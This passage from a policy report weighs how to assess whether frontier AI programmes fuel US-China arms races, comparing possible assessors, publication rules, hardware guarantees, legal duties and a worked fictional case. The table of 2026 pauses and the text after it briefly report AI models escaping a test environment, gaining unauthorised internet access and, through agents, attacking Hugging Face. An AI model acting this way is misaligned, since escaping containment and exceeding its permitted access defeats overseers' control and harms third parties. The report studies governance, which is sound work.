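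Two of the initiative's tasks come close to a race and stability assessment. The first would look for ways to avoid or reduce security threats from competition over AI and to keep the United States ahead. The second would study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a single secure project, taking "geopolitical considerations" into account. Jim Mitre warns in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a crash project of this kind might spur China to race and make the world less stable. A serious study would have to estimate China's response, but the Pentagon would be assessing a project that it would also run.

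It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. Congress was still negotiating the 2027 act in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that it would be settled at the same time as defence spending.

### Civilian agencies and Congress's analysts

CAISI has the technical skill to test frontier models and has shown that it can check a developer's claims with private tests, but it is less well equipped to judge nuclear forces. Foreign trust is a bigger problem. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so a Chinese official would have little reason to treat its assessments as neutral. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the department tightened those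 restrictions again in November 2026, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

The White House now has its own task force, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Another of its leaders, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research, also sits on the Section 1535 committee. The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That list omits how other countries might react to American programmes. Representative Lori Trahan has criticised the task force for lacking authorisation from Congress. Without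 that authorisation, a president could also easily drop it.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, suggested in October that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to check their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This arrangement would suit assessments of arms-race effects. Kupor also said that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing. He may be right, but an assessor would have to test that claim for each programme. If the task force assumed it from the start, it would be deciding the main question without evidence.

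Congress's own analysts are more independent of the president. The Office of Technology Assessment produced the best of the Cold War examples, its comparison of ways to base the MX missile, but Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) is a two-page guide to a very long law, so it covers the AI Futures Steering Committee in one sentence. A full assessment would need a larger team with AI specialists. The Government Accountability Office could more easily audit other people's assessments, as it did with the impact statements in 1978.

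Analysts working for Congress would still need documents from developers. President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work and to handle those requests jointly with it, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Several leading developers are now contractors, so an analyst who asked one of them about a military programme could face delays, and the administration would know what Congress was looking into.

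### The United Nations and the US-China dialogue

An international body would be the assessor both countries were most likely to trust, but also the least likely to see secret information. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to summarise existing research once a year. Its remit excludes military uses, but it could still give both countries a shared account of how fast AI is improving, which would make it harder for either to exaggerate the other's progress.

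In November 2026, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement calling for a UN role in governing military AI, according to *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* on the Egyptian news site El Balad. The same month, President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. An international inspector with access to American training plans therefore looks very unlikely for now.

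Direct talks between the two governments have gone further. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

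A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments planned another round for 27 November, but it is not clear what, if anything, that round settled.

On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. If both sides believed the promise, it could ease the fear that a machine might start a war. It would not help a government worried about its submarines or about falling permanently behind.

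The dialogue would mainly help an assessor find out how the other side interprets a programme. American officials could share the public part of an assessment and ask their Chinese counterparts what they made of it. The answers might be tactical, but a serious misreading would probably show, as it did in Swaine's crisis simulation. The incident channel wouldn't suit this purpose because it is for things that have already gone wrong. A closer precedent is the 1988 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other in advance about launches of long-range ballistic missiles. A government could similarly give notice that a new data centre would start training a commercial model in March. The rival might not believe it, but could at least check the claim against satellite pictures and, later, the model itself.

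### How the five compare

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, and they apply mainly to the United States.

| Assessor | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Staying power | Rivals' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Excellent on its own programme, weak on governments | Its own plans | Poor; better with embedded evaluators | Until the company changes its policy | Low |
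| Defence ministry | Good on foreign forces, weaker on commercial competition | Intelligence, and some of its suppliers' plans | Poor, because it is a customer | Strong for the ministry, weak for a temporary committee | Very low abroad |
| Civilian agency | Good on models, weak on nuclear forces | What developers offer or the law requires | Fair, but it answers to the president | Fair | Fair among companies, low abroad |
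| Legislature's analysts | Good at auditing, short of specialists | Fair, and the executive can obstruct it | Good | Fair; Congress can close an office | Fair among companies, low abroad |
| International body | Good on published research | Poor | Good | Fair, if members keep paying | Highest |

The best choice of assessor depends on which effect matters most. If a programme is likely to affect only how fast and how carefully its competitors work, embedded evaluators who report to the board may be enough. If a foreign government might see the programme as a security threat, the assessor needs intelligence that no company should hold.

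For those programmes, a civilian agency with a small security-cleared team seems the least bad choice of lead author. The developer would supply its plans, and the defence and intelligence agencies would comment in writing. Congress's auditors would then check a sample. The arms control agency had to work from incomplete budget documents, so the civilian agency would need a legal right to see the documents and enough staff to read them.

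### What existing rules already require

No existing safety rule appears to require frontier developers to assess their effects on arms races or strategic stability. The closest is probably the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks to public safety and society, but could choose whether to include a dangerous race among them. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

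California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All of these duties depend on a definition of catastrophic risk, shared with New York and Illinois, that leaves out how rivals react.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies mention competitors only to set out how the company should respond to them. OpenAI's policy, for example, does not require the company to estimate whether its own release would lead a rival to lower its safeguards.

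In the similar White House accord of 29 September 2026, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do and how they behave. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. El Cronista notes that the administration has not given the new task force any role in enforcing it.

Still, the accord could be a convenient place to start, because most of the leading American developers signed it together. They could ask their outside reviewers to add one page on how each major programme might change competitors' schedules and testing. If they all did this in the same quarter, no company would have to go first. The page would take little work, but because it would be voluntary, companies would probably drop it first when a deadline was close.

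### What to publish

Governments classify their own information, and anyone who leaks it may go to prison. A company protects its plans as trade secrets and can usually publish them. An assessment that combines government and company information needs three levels of access: public, confidential to the company and the assessor, and classified.

| Information | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives compared, and the likely direction of each effect | Public | Outsiders can find mistakes and missing options |
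| Purpose and rough size of a data centre | Public | Rivals will see the building anyway and may assume the worst |
| Release date and testing schedule | Confidential until release | A competitor could use them to get ahead |
| New training methods | Confidential | Competitors could copy them |
| How close the developer is to its rivals | Depends on the case | A close rival may cut its testing if it learns how close it is |
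| What foreign officials privately believe | Classified | Publication could expose the source |
| Weaknesses in nuclear forces or command systems | Classified | An attacker could use them |

American law already contains one important exception. Information about nuclear weapon design, known as Restricted Data, is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Harrigan proposes that the Pentagon consider borrowing from these rules to stop dangerous AI systems from spreading. If Congress extended the nuclear rule itself to AI, a developer might not be free to publish an assessment of its own programme. Outsiders could then learn about the programme only from satellite pictures and rumours, which produce the worst guesses.

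California has a sensible rule for less extreme cases. A developer that removes information from a published safety document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If the same rule applied to race assessments, readers could tell whether a developer had withheld a trade secret or failed to make an argument, and an auditor could later check whether the stated reason was true.

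The public part also needs careful wording, because foreign officials will read it. CNAS recommends opening channels with China on AGI, holding an exercise to test how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to steal the technology if China develops it first. A research organisation can publish these recommendations together, but if an official assessment did so, Beijing would probably pay more attention to the theft than to the channels.

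### Testing a public summary, a classified annex and a recorded dissent

One workable layout is a public summary that gives the conclusion and the reasons, a classified annex for evidence that has to stay secret, and a signed dissent from any contributor who disagrees and wants to add one. Section 1535 provides for the summary and the annex but not for dissents.

For the fictional company with the 6-billion-dollar programme, the assessors might estimate in the summary that an announced programme would bring the main foreign rival's next release forward by one to five months, and a quiet one by up to two months. They would explain in the annex how they learned the rival's schedule. In a dissent, one contributor might argue that the quiet programme is more dangerous because the foreign government would misread the unexplained data centre.

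The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of readers. If, for illustration, each reader independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the annex in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 per cent with 20 readers and 63 per cent with 100. Splitting the annex limits what each reader can leak, and few readers need both the training method and the intelligence about foreign forces. It also helps to leave out details that the conclusion doesn't need. For example, a forecast can rely on a method being easy to copy without describing how the method works.

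Rivals can also learn from whether a summary has a withheld annex and how long it is. If nine summaries have none and the tenth has a long one, they will guess which programme matters. Attaching an annex to every full assessment, and not revealing its length, would hide most of this information.

**Capture.** An author who depends on the developer or the defence ministry may soften the conclusion. A signed dissent makes this harder, but only if the public hears about it. In the classified American intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, saying the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The public version left out that dissent and many of the estimate's other caveats, and the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the omissions in 2004. The public summary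 of an AI assessment should therefore state how many contributors dissented and in which direction, and someone other than the lead author should check the summary against the annex.

Dissent also requires people with different interests. Every named member of the Section 1535 committee works in the same department, so giving them a right to dissent might change little. A diplomat or an official from a civilian agency would be more likely to use that right.

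The layout's weakest point is the risk of empty paperwork, because authors can use the annex as an excuse to keep the summary vague. A rule on minimum content would help by requiring each summary to identify at least one rival, compare at least two versions of the programme, give a range for each main effect and make one forecast that outsiders can check by a stated date. If secrecy ruled out one of these, the authors would have to say so and put the missing item in the annex.

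Auditors with security clearance could then read a random sample. If 4 of a year's 20 assessments were empty and the auditors read 5, they would have a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one. They could judge whether an assessment contained real analysis, but not whether its forecasts were right until the rival released its model.

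## Turning a finding into a decision, with a worked assessment

Once the assessors have signed their findings, the people who asked for the assessment can let the programme proceed, let it proceed with changes, delay it, seek a reciprocal step from a rival, or stop it.

Many programmes should proceed, because an assessment will often show that they make little difference to rivals. Changes make sense when the problem is how a company runs its programme, such as its publicity or secrecy, and the company can fix this without giving up the model.

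A delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

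A delay also needs conditions for ending it. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most only cover withdrawal by a single state. For a limit on AI, he recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. He also warns that developers who expect a limit to expire can spend the wait preparing to speed up. A company that delays its own programme will be tempted to do the same, so its board should write down which test results or security improvements would end the delay.

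A company or government seeks a reciprocal step by offering to hold back if a rival does the same. This suits a close contest, where holding back alone could give the lead to someone less careful. But two American companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A government could avoid the problem by ordering both companies to wait.

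Stopping a programme is justified if every version of it would do serious harm and nobody else would soon do the same thing. These conditions will rarely both hold for a general-purpose model. They are more likely to hold for one part of a programme, such as a contract to track submarines, which the company can drop while keeping the rest.

### Changes that make a programme less threatening

Giving notice is the easiest change. The developer tells rival companies or a foreign government how large a training run it plans, when the run will start and what the model is for, so they don't have to guess from satellite pictures. The main weakness is that a close rival may respond by racing to get ahead. The developer can reduce this danger by announcing the size and date of the run but not its expected results.

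In a staged release, a small group, such as people who defend hospitals and power companies against hackers, gets the model first. This gives defenders a head start and gives rivals time to see what the model can do. But the developer's own researchers usually have the model throughout, so the company's lead can keep growing while customers wait.

A waiting period for research would deal with part of this problem. Anthropic is trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

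Tighter security stops a rival from stealing the model and catching up quickly. It may also ease some of the fear that makes the leader hurry. However, it also makes the lead last longer, which gives a rival government more to worry about.

Sharing safety work makes it easier for every company to be cautious. If one company publishes a reliable way to catch a model cheating, its competitors don't have to spend months inventing their own. But they may use the time they save to build models faster, and some safety methods also make models more useful.

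A developer could also let rivals' researchers use a new model as soon as its own staff do. If one company had the best AI programmer, its competitors could use it too, so the company could no longer use it to extend its lead. The competitors' safety teams might also find faults that the company had missed. The main weakness is that access helps slower companies catch up, which could speed up the whole field. The company could also defeat the purpose by charging a very high price or supplying a weaker version.

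### Hardware-based assurances

A more ambitious idea is to use AI chips to show a rival that a programme is not undermining the rival's nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a trusted second processor to each AI chip and protecting both against tampering. The second processor could let outsiders check claims about the chip's work without revealing the model, for example that no training run in a data centre exceeded an agreed size. It could also block forbidden work.

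Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise such chips might support. In a balance-of-power guarantee, a state promises not to get too far ahead in AI. It might cap its training runs, share access to its best models, or let rivals veto new ones. A cap on training runs is fairly easy to check, but better algorithms would still produce better models under the cap. The leading state would also give up much of its advantage.

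In a sovereignty guarantee, the leading state keeps its advantage and promises only not to threaten others' security, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The leader would much prefer this, but compliance would be very hard to verify. Inspectors could probably recognise a new missile defence, but nobody can list in advance every discovery that might reveal a submarine's location. In the long run, inspectors would have to monitor the country's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie think this might be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems on trusted chips eventually do most of the research, though it would still be intrusive.

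The lagging state also has a good reason to refuse a sovereignty guarantee. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the state could be too far behind to bargain, so it may prefer to demand limits now.

Both sides would have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, very thoroughly. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of testing at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be over 99 per cent. Sampling is a good defence against a secret training run, which needs many chips. But a single doctored device might be enough to smuggle out a finished model, and the inspectors would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of testing it.

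Aarne and Petrie also ask whether two states would keep an agreement that relied on these chips. Suppose each state values winning the race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the first to break the agreement wins 75 per cent of the time. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe, and keeping it is worth 1. The two are equal when the risk of catastrophe is about 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Aarne and Petrie give. But if a state values winning at three times the present balance, the break-even risk rises to about 56 per cent, so the agreement depends on neither government valuing victory much more than peace.

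A company planning a programme for next year can't rely on any of this, because the technology is still a proposal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if only a few trusted chips existed, they could be used to test the finished model, so that outsiders could believe the results. Chips with verifiable records could also support a warning that a model had behaved dangerously, which a rival might otherwise dismiss as a trick.

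### What the law could require

If an assessment recommends a three-month delay and the company disagrees, what happens next depends on whether the law requires anyone to publish the finding or respond to it, and on whether a regulator has the power to block the programme.

If the company's only duty is to publish the finding, it can do so and carry on, because that duty gives it no reason to engage with the finding. Outsiders can still point out mistakes, and investors and foreign governments can react. This is the least burdensome legal effect, and it resembles that of the arms control impact statements, which Congress required from 1975, with a public version also required from 1978.

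A duty to answer would require the board to reply in writing by a deadline and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Under a similar American rule, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond formally to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, and can refuse it but must do so openly. If an AI company replied that it rejected a recommended delay because it expected its rival to keep going, people could later check whether the rival did. A company could still give an empty answer, so the law should require its board to name the assumption it disputes.

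A power to block is much stronger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for a law on the safety of frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups can't. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers part of this objection, but he leaves the exact boundary to a regulator. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects instead that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

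The power to block a programme because of its effects on arms races has two further problems. Forecasts of a rival's response are seldom good enough to justify cancelling a programme worth billions. A national regulator can also stop only companies within its reach, so blocking a programme might give a foreign rival the lead. But if an order covers every domestic developer, none of them has to slow down first, and they don't need a private agreement to slow down together.

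A duty to answer, with a published summary, therefore seems the best general rule for race and stability assessments. If a foreign government might see a programme as a threat, a regulator could also have the power to delay its start for a short, fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to give diplomats time to explain it first.

### Did anyone match the pauses of 2026?

A one-sided delay is much less useful if rivals ignore it. In 2026 several developers promised to slow down and some did, so there is now a little evidence on how others respond.

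The pledges spread quickly. About 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The White House accord followed on 29 September. On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay, and OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. Yet Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after the first essay.

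The pledges could be sincere even if nobody acts on them unilaterally. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, an economist who helped develop the Chicago model, says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

The developers' conduct is a better test:

| When | Developer | What it did | Reason it gave |
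|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| By mid-September 2026 | Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | To reach a higher standard of security and alignment |

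Heath (2026) reports the August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* covers Meta, whose chief executive also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

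None of these is a clear case of one developer matching another. OpenAI paused after its own models had broken out, and Anthropic had been calling for a slowdown for weeks before it announced its delay. They also had a common reason for caution. Amodei's first essay says that two events changed his mind, one of which was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and he urged every developer to act as if it had happened to them. Several companies could have become more careful in response to the attack rather than to each other's restraint.

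Google may not have slowed down at all. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had probably planned them well before the first essay, so the releases are weak evidence of how it responded.

Outsiders can't fully check even the delays that happened. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knows its original training date, though the company told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic still released several finished models during the autumn and continued its smaller research projects. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws that led to its September pause. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses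 in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, and they said they had not verified the repairs to those weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic's delay will slow its progress. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

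Amodei thinks restraint spreads through what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This could well work for admitting outside evaluators, which OpenAI promised to copy. It is less likely to work for a delay, because a rival that copied it would risk falling behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by staying near the front.

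Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. This does not show that investors reward restraint, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

By early December 2026, developers had matched each other's promises within hours, but there was no good evidence that any had matched a rival's delay. Anthropic's announcement was only days old, and a rival could have postponed a training run without outsiders noticing. An assessor could reasonably put the chance that a rival matches a one-sided six-month delay at between 10 and 40 per cent. This range is a judgement, and there is too little evidence to narrow it.

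### A worked assessment

Larch, a fictional developer, wants to spend $3 billion on a model that will take 2 × 10²⁷ operations to train. It is two months ahead of its main rival, Cedar, a foreign developer with its government's support. Larch expects the new model to raise this lead to eight months. (All the figures about Larch and Cedar are invented, including the expert panel's estimates.)

The training run is 20 times larger than the American threshold, and the lead would grow by six months, so the screening triggers a full assessment before Larch commits the money. A civilian agency with security-cleared staff leads the assessment, because Cedar's government might see the programme as a threat.

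The assessors start with the baseline. Without the programme, they expect Cedar to release its next model in month 12 after ten weeks of testing, and Larch to stay about two months ahead. They then compare three versions of the programme:

- **Going ahead.** Larch starts training at once, tests the model for eight weeks and releases it to everyone.
- **Staged release with notice.** Larch tells Cedar's government the size and date of the training run two months before it starts. Only defenders against cyberattacks get the model for the first three months, and Larch does not use it to develop a successor during that time. Testing continues into this stage, for 14 weeks in all. General release comes three months later, so the public lead is 8 − 3 = 5 months.
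- **A six-month delay.** The lead after release is 8 − 6 = 2 months if Cedar carries on as before. But Larch has only its old model until then, so Cedar could pass it after two months and be four months ahead by the time the new model appears.

The panel gives separate estimates for a delay that Cedar matches and one that it doesn't:

| | Go ahead | Staged release with notice | Delay, Cedar matches it | Delay, Cedar does not |
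|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's next release | 2 to 5 months earlier | 1 to 3 months earlier | 4 to 6 months later | 0 to 4 months earlier |
| Cedar's testing | 4 to 8 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks | 12 to 16 weeks | 4 to 10 weeks |
| Larch's testing | 8 weeks | 14 weeks | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Chance of passing the preventive-attack threshold | 2 to 6% | 1 to 3% | 0.5 to 1.5% | 1 to 5% |

For the last row, the assessors reuse the threshold from the bargaining model and ask how likely Cedar's government is to believe that its chance of winning a conflict will fall from 60 per cent to below 15. If Cedar ignores the delay and takes the lead, Larch's government might have the same fear, so the last column covers both governments. Larch's testing also falls to eight weeks in that column, because the company is behind and in a hurry.

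The assessors need a common unit to rank the options. They assume that each company's new model has a 6 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, less 0.3 percentage points for each week of testing. The midpoint estimates for going ahead are 8 weeks of testing for Larch and 6 for Cedar, so the chance is 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.6 per cent for Larch's model and 6 − 0.3 × 6 = 4.2 per cent for Cedar's. The chance of passing the attack threshold adds 4 points, for a total of 11.8.

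| Option | Accident with Larch's model | Accident with Cedar's model | Attack threshold | Total | Range of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 11.8 | 9.2 to 14.4 |
| Staged release with notice | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 to 9.0 |
| Delay, Cedar matches it | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Delay, Cedar does not | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 7.6 to 13.4 |

The panel thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Cedar will match the delay. The delay's expected total is therefore 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.75 × 10.5 = 8.9. Staged release ranks first with 7.4, followed by the delay with 8.9 and going ahead with 11.8.

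The ranking reverses if the chance that Cedar would match the delay is above 48 per cent, because the delay then has a lower total than staged release. This break-even point hardly depends on how much worse an attack would be than an accident. If an attack counts ten times as much, it moves only to 49 per cent. The assessors should therefore spend their remaining time finding out what Cedar would do rather than debating the weights.

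Whether Larch would stick to its testing plan matters almost as much. If the company could bind itself to 16 weeks of testing even after falling behind, an unmatched delay would score 8.1 instead of 10.5, and the break-even chance would drop to 17 per cent. With the panel's estimate of 25 per cent, the delay would score 7.1, slightly better than staged release. The difference is too small to decide between the two options, but it shows why the board should ask whether the company would keep its promise under pressure.

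Staged release does better than going ahead throughout the panel's ranges. That would change if the notice frightened Cedar's government instead of calming it, which is why one panel member dissents. With everything else at its midpoint, going ahead would be the better choice only if the chance of passing the attack threshold under staged release exceeded 6.4 per cent, about three times the panel's estimate.

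The totals leave out the programme's benefits and costs. Suppose staged release would cost Larch $200 million in sales and a one-sided delay would cost it $900 million. Staged release would then cost about $45 million for each percentage point of risk it removes compared with going ahead (200 ÷ 4.4). The delay would cost far more than staged release and, on the panel's estimates, leave more risk. The calculation also covers only one rival. A real assessment would repeat it for Larch's other competitors, separately and together.

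Larch can plan a staged release and, before choosing between this and a delay, ask its government to offer Cedar a mutual six-month delay. If Cedar accepts a quarter of the time and keeps its word, the expected total is 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.75 × 7.4 = 6.6, which is better than any one-sided option. Cedar could also accept and then cheat, which would leave Larch with the results of an unmatched delay. The offer is still better than a staged release alone unless more than 52 per cent of acceptances would be false.

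The two sides would need a way to check the delay and a way to end it. Finke recommends four months' notice before a state withdraws from an AI treaty, partly because a large data centre takes time to build. But Cedar already has a data centre and could restart training in days, and four months would be most of the delay. On-site inspectors would be more useful than a long notice period.

The board replies in writing that it accepts the staged release and the notice but rejects a one-sided delay, because it thinks Cedar is less than 48 per cent likely to match the delay. It asks the government to offer a mutual delay instead. It will reopen the assessment if Cedar brings its release forward by more than three months, or if testing shows that the model could help someone find submarines. If Cedar refuses the offer, the assessors expect it to release its next model between months 9 and 11,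 and the public summary includes this forecast. A release in month 7 would mean that the assessors had underestimated Cedar's reaction or that something else had sped up the release, and Larch's next assessment should start by finding out which.
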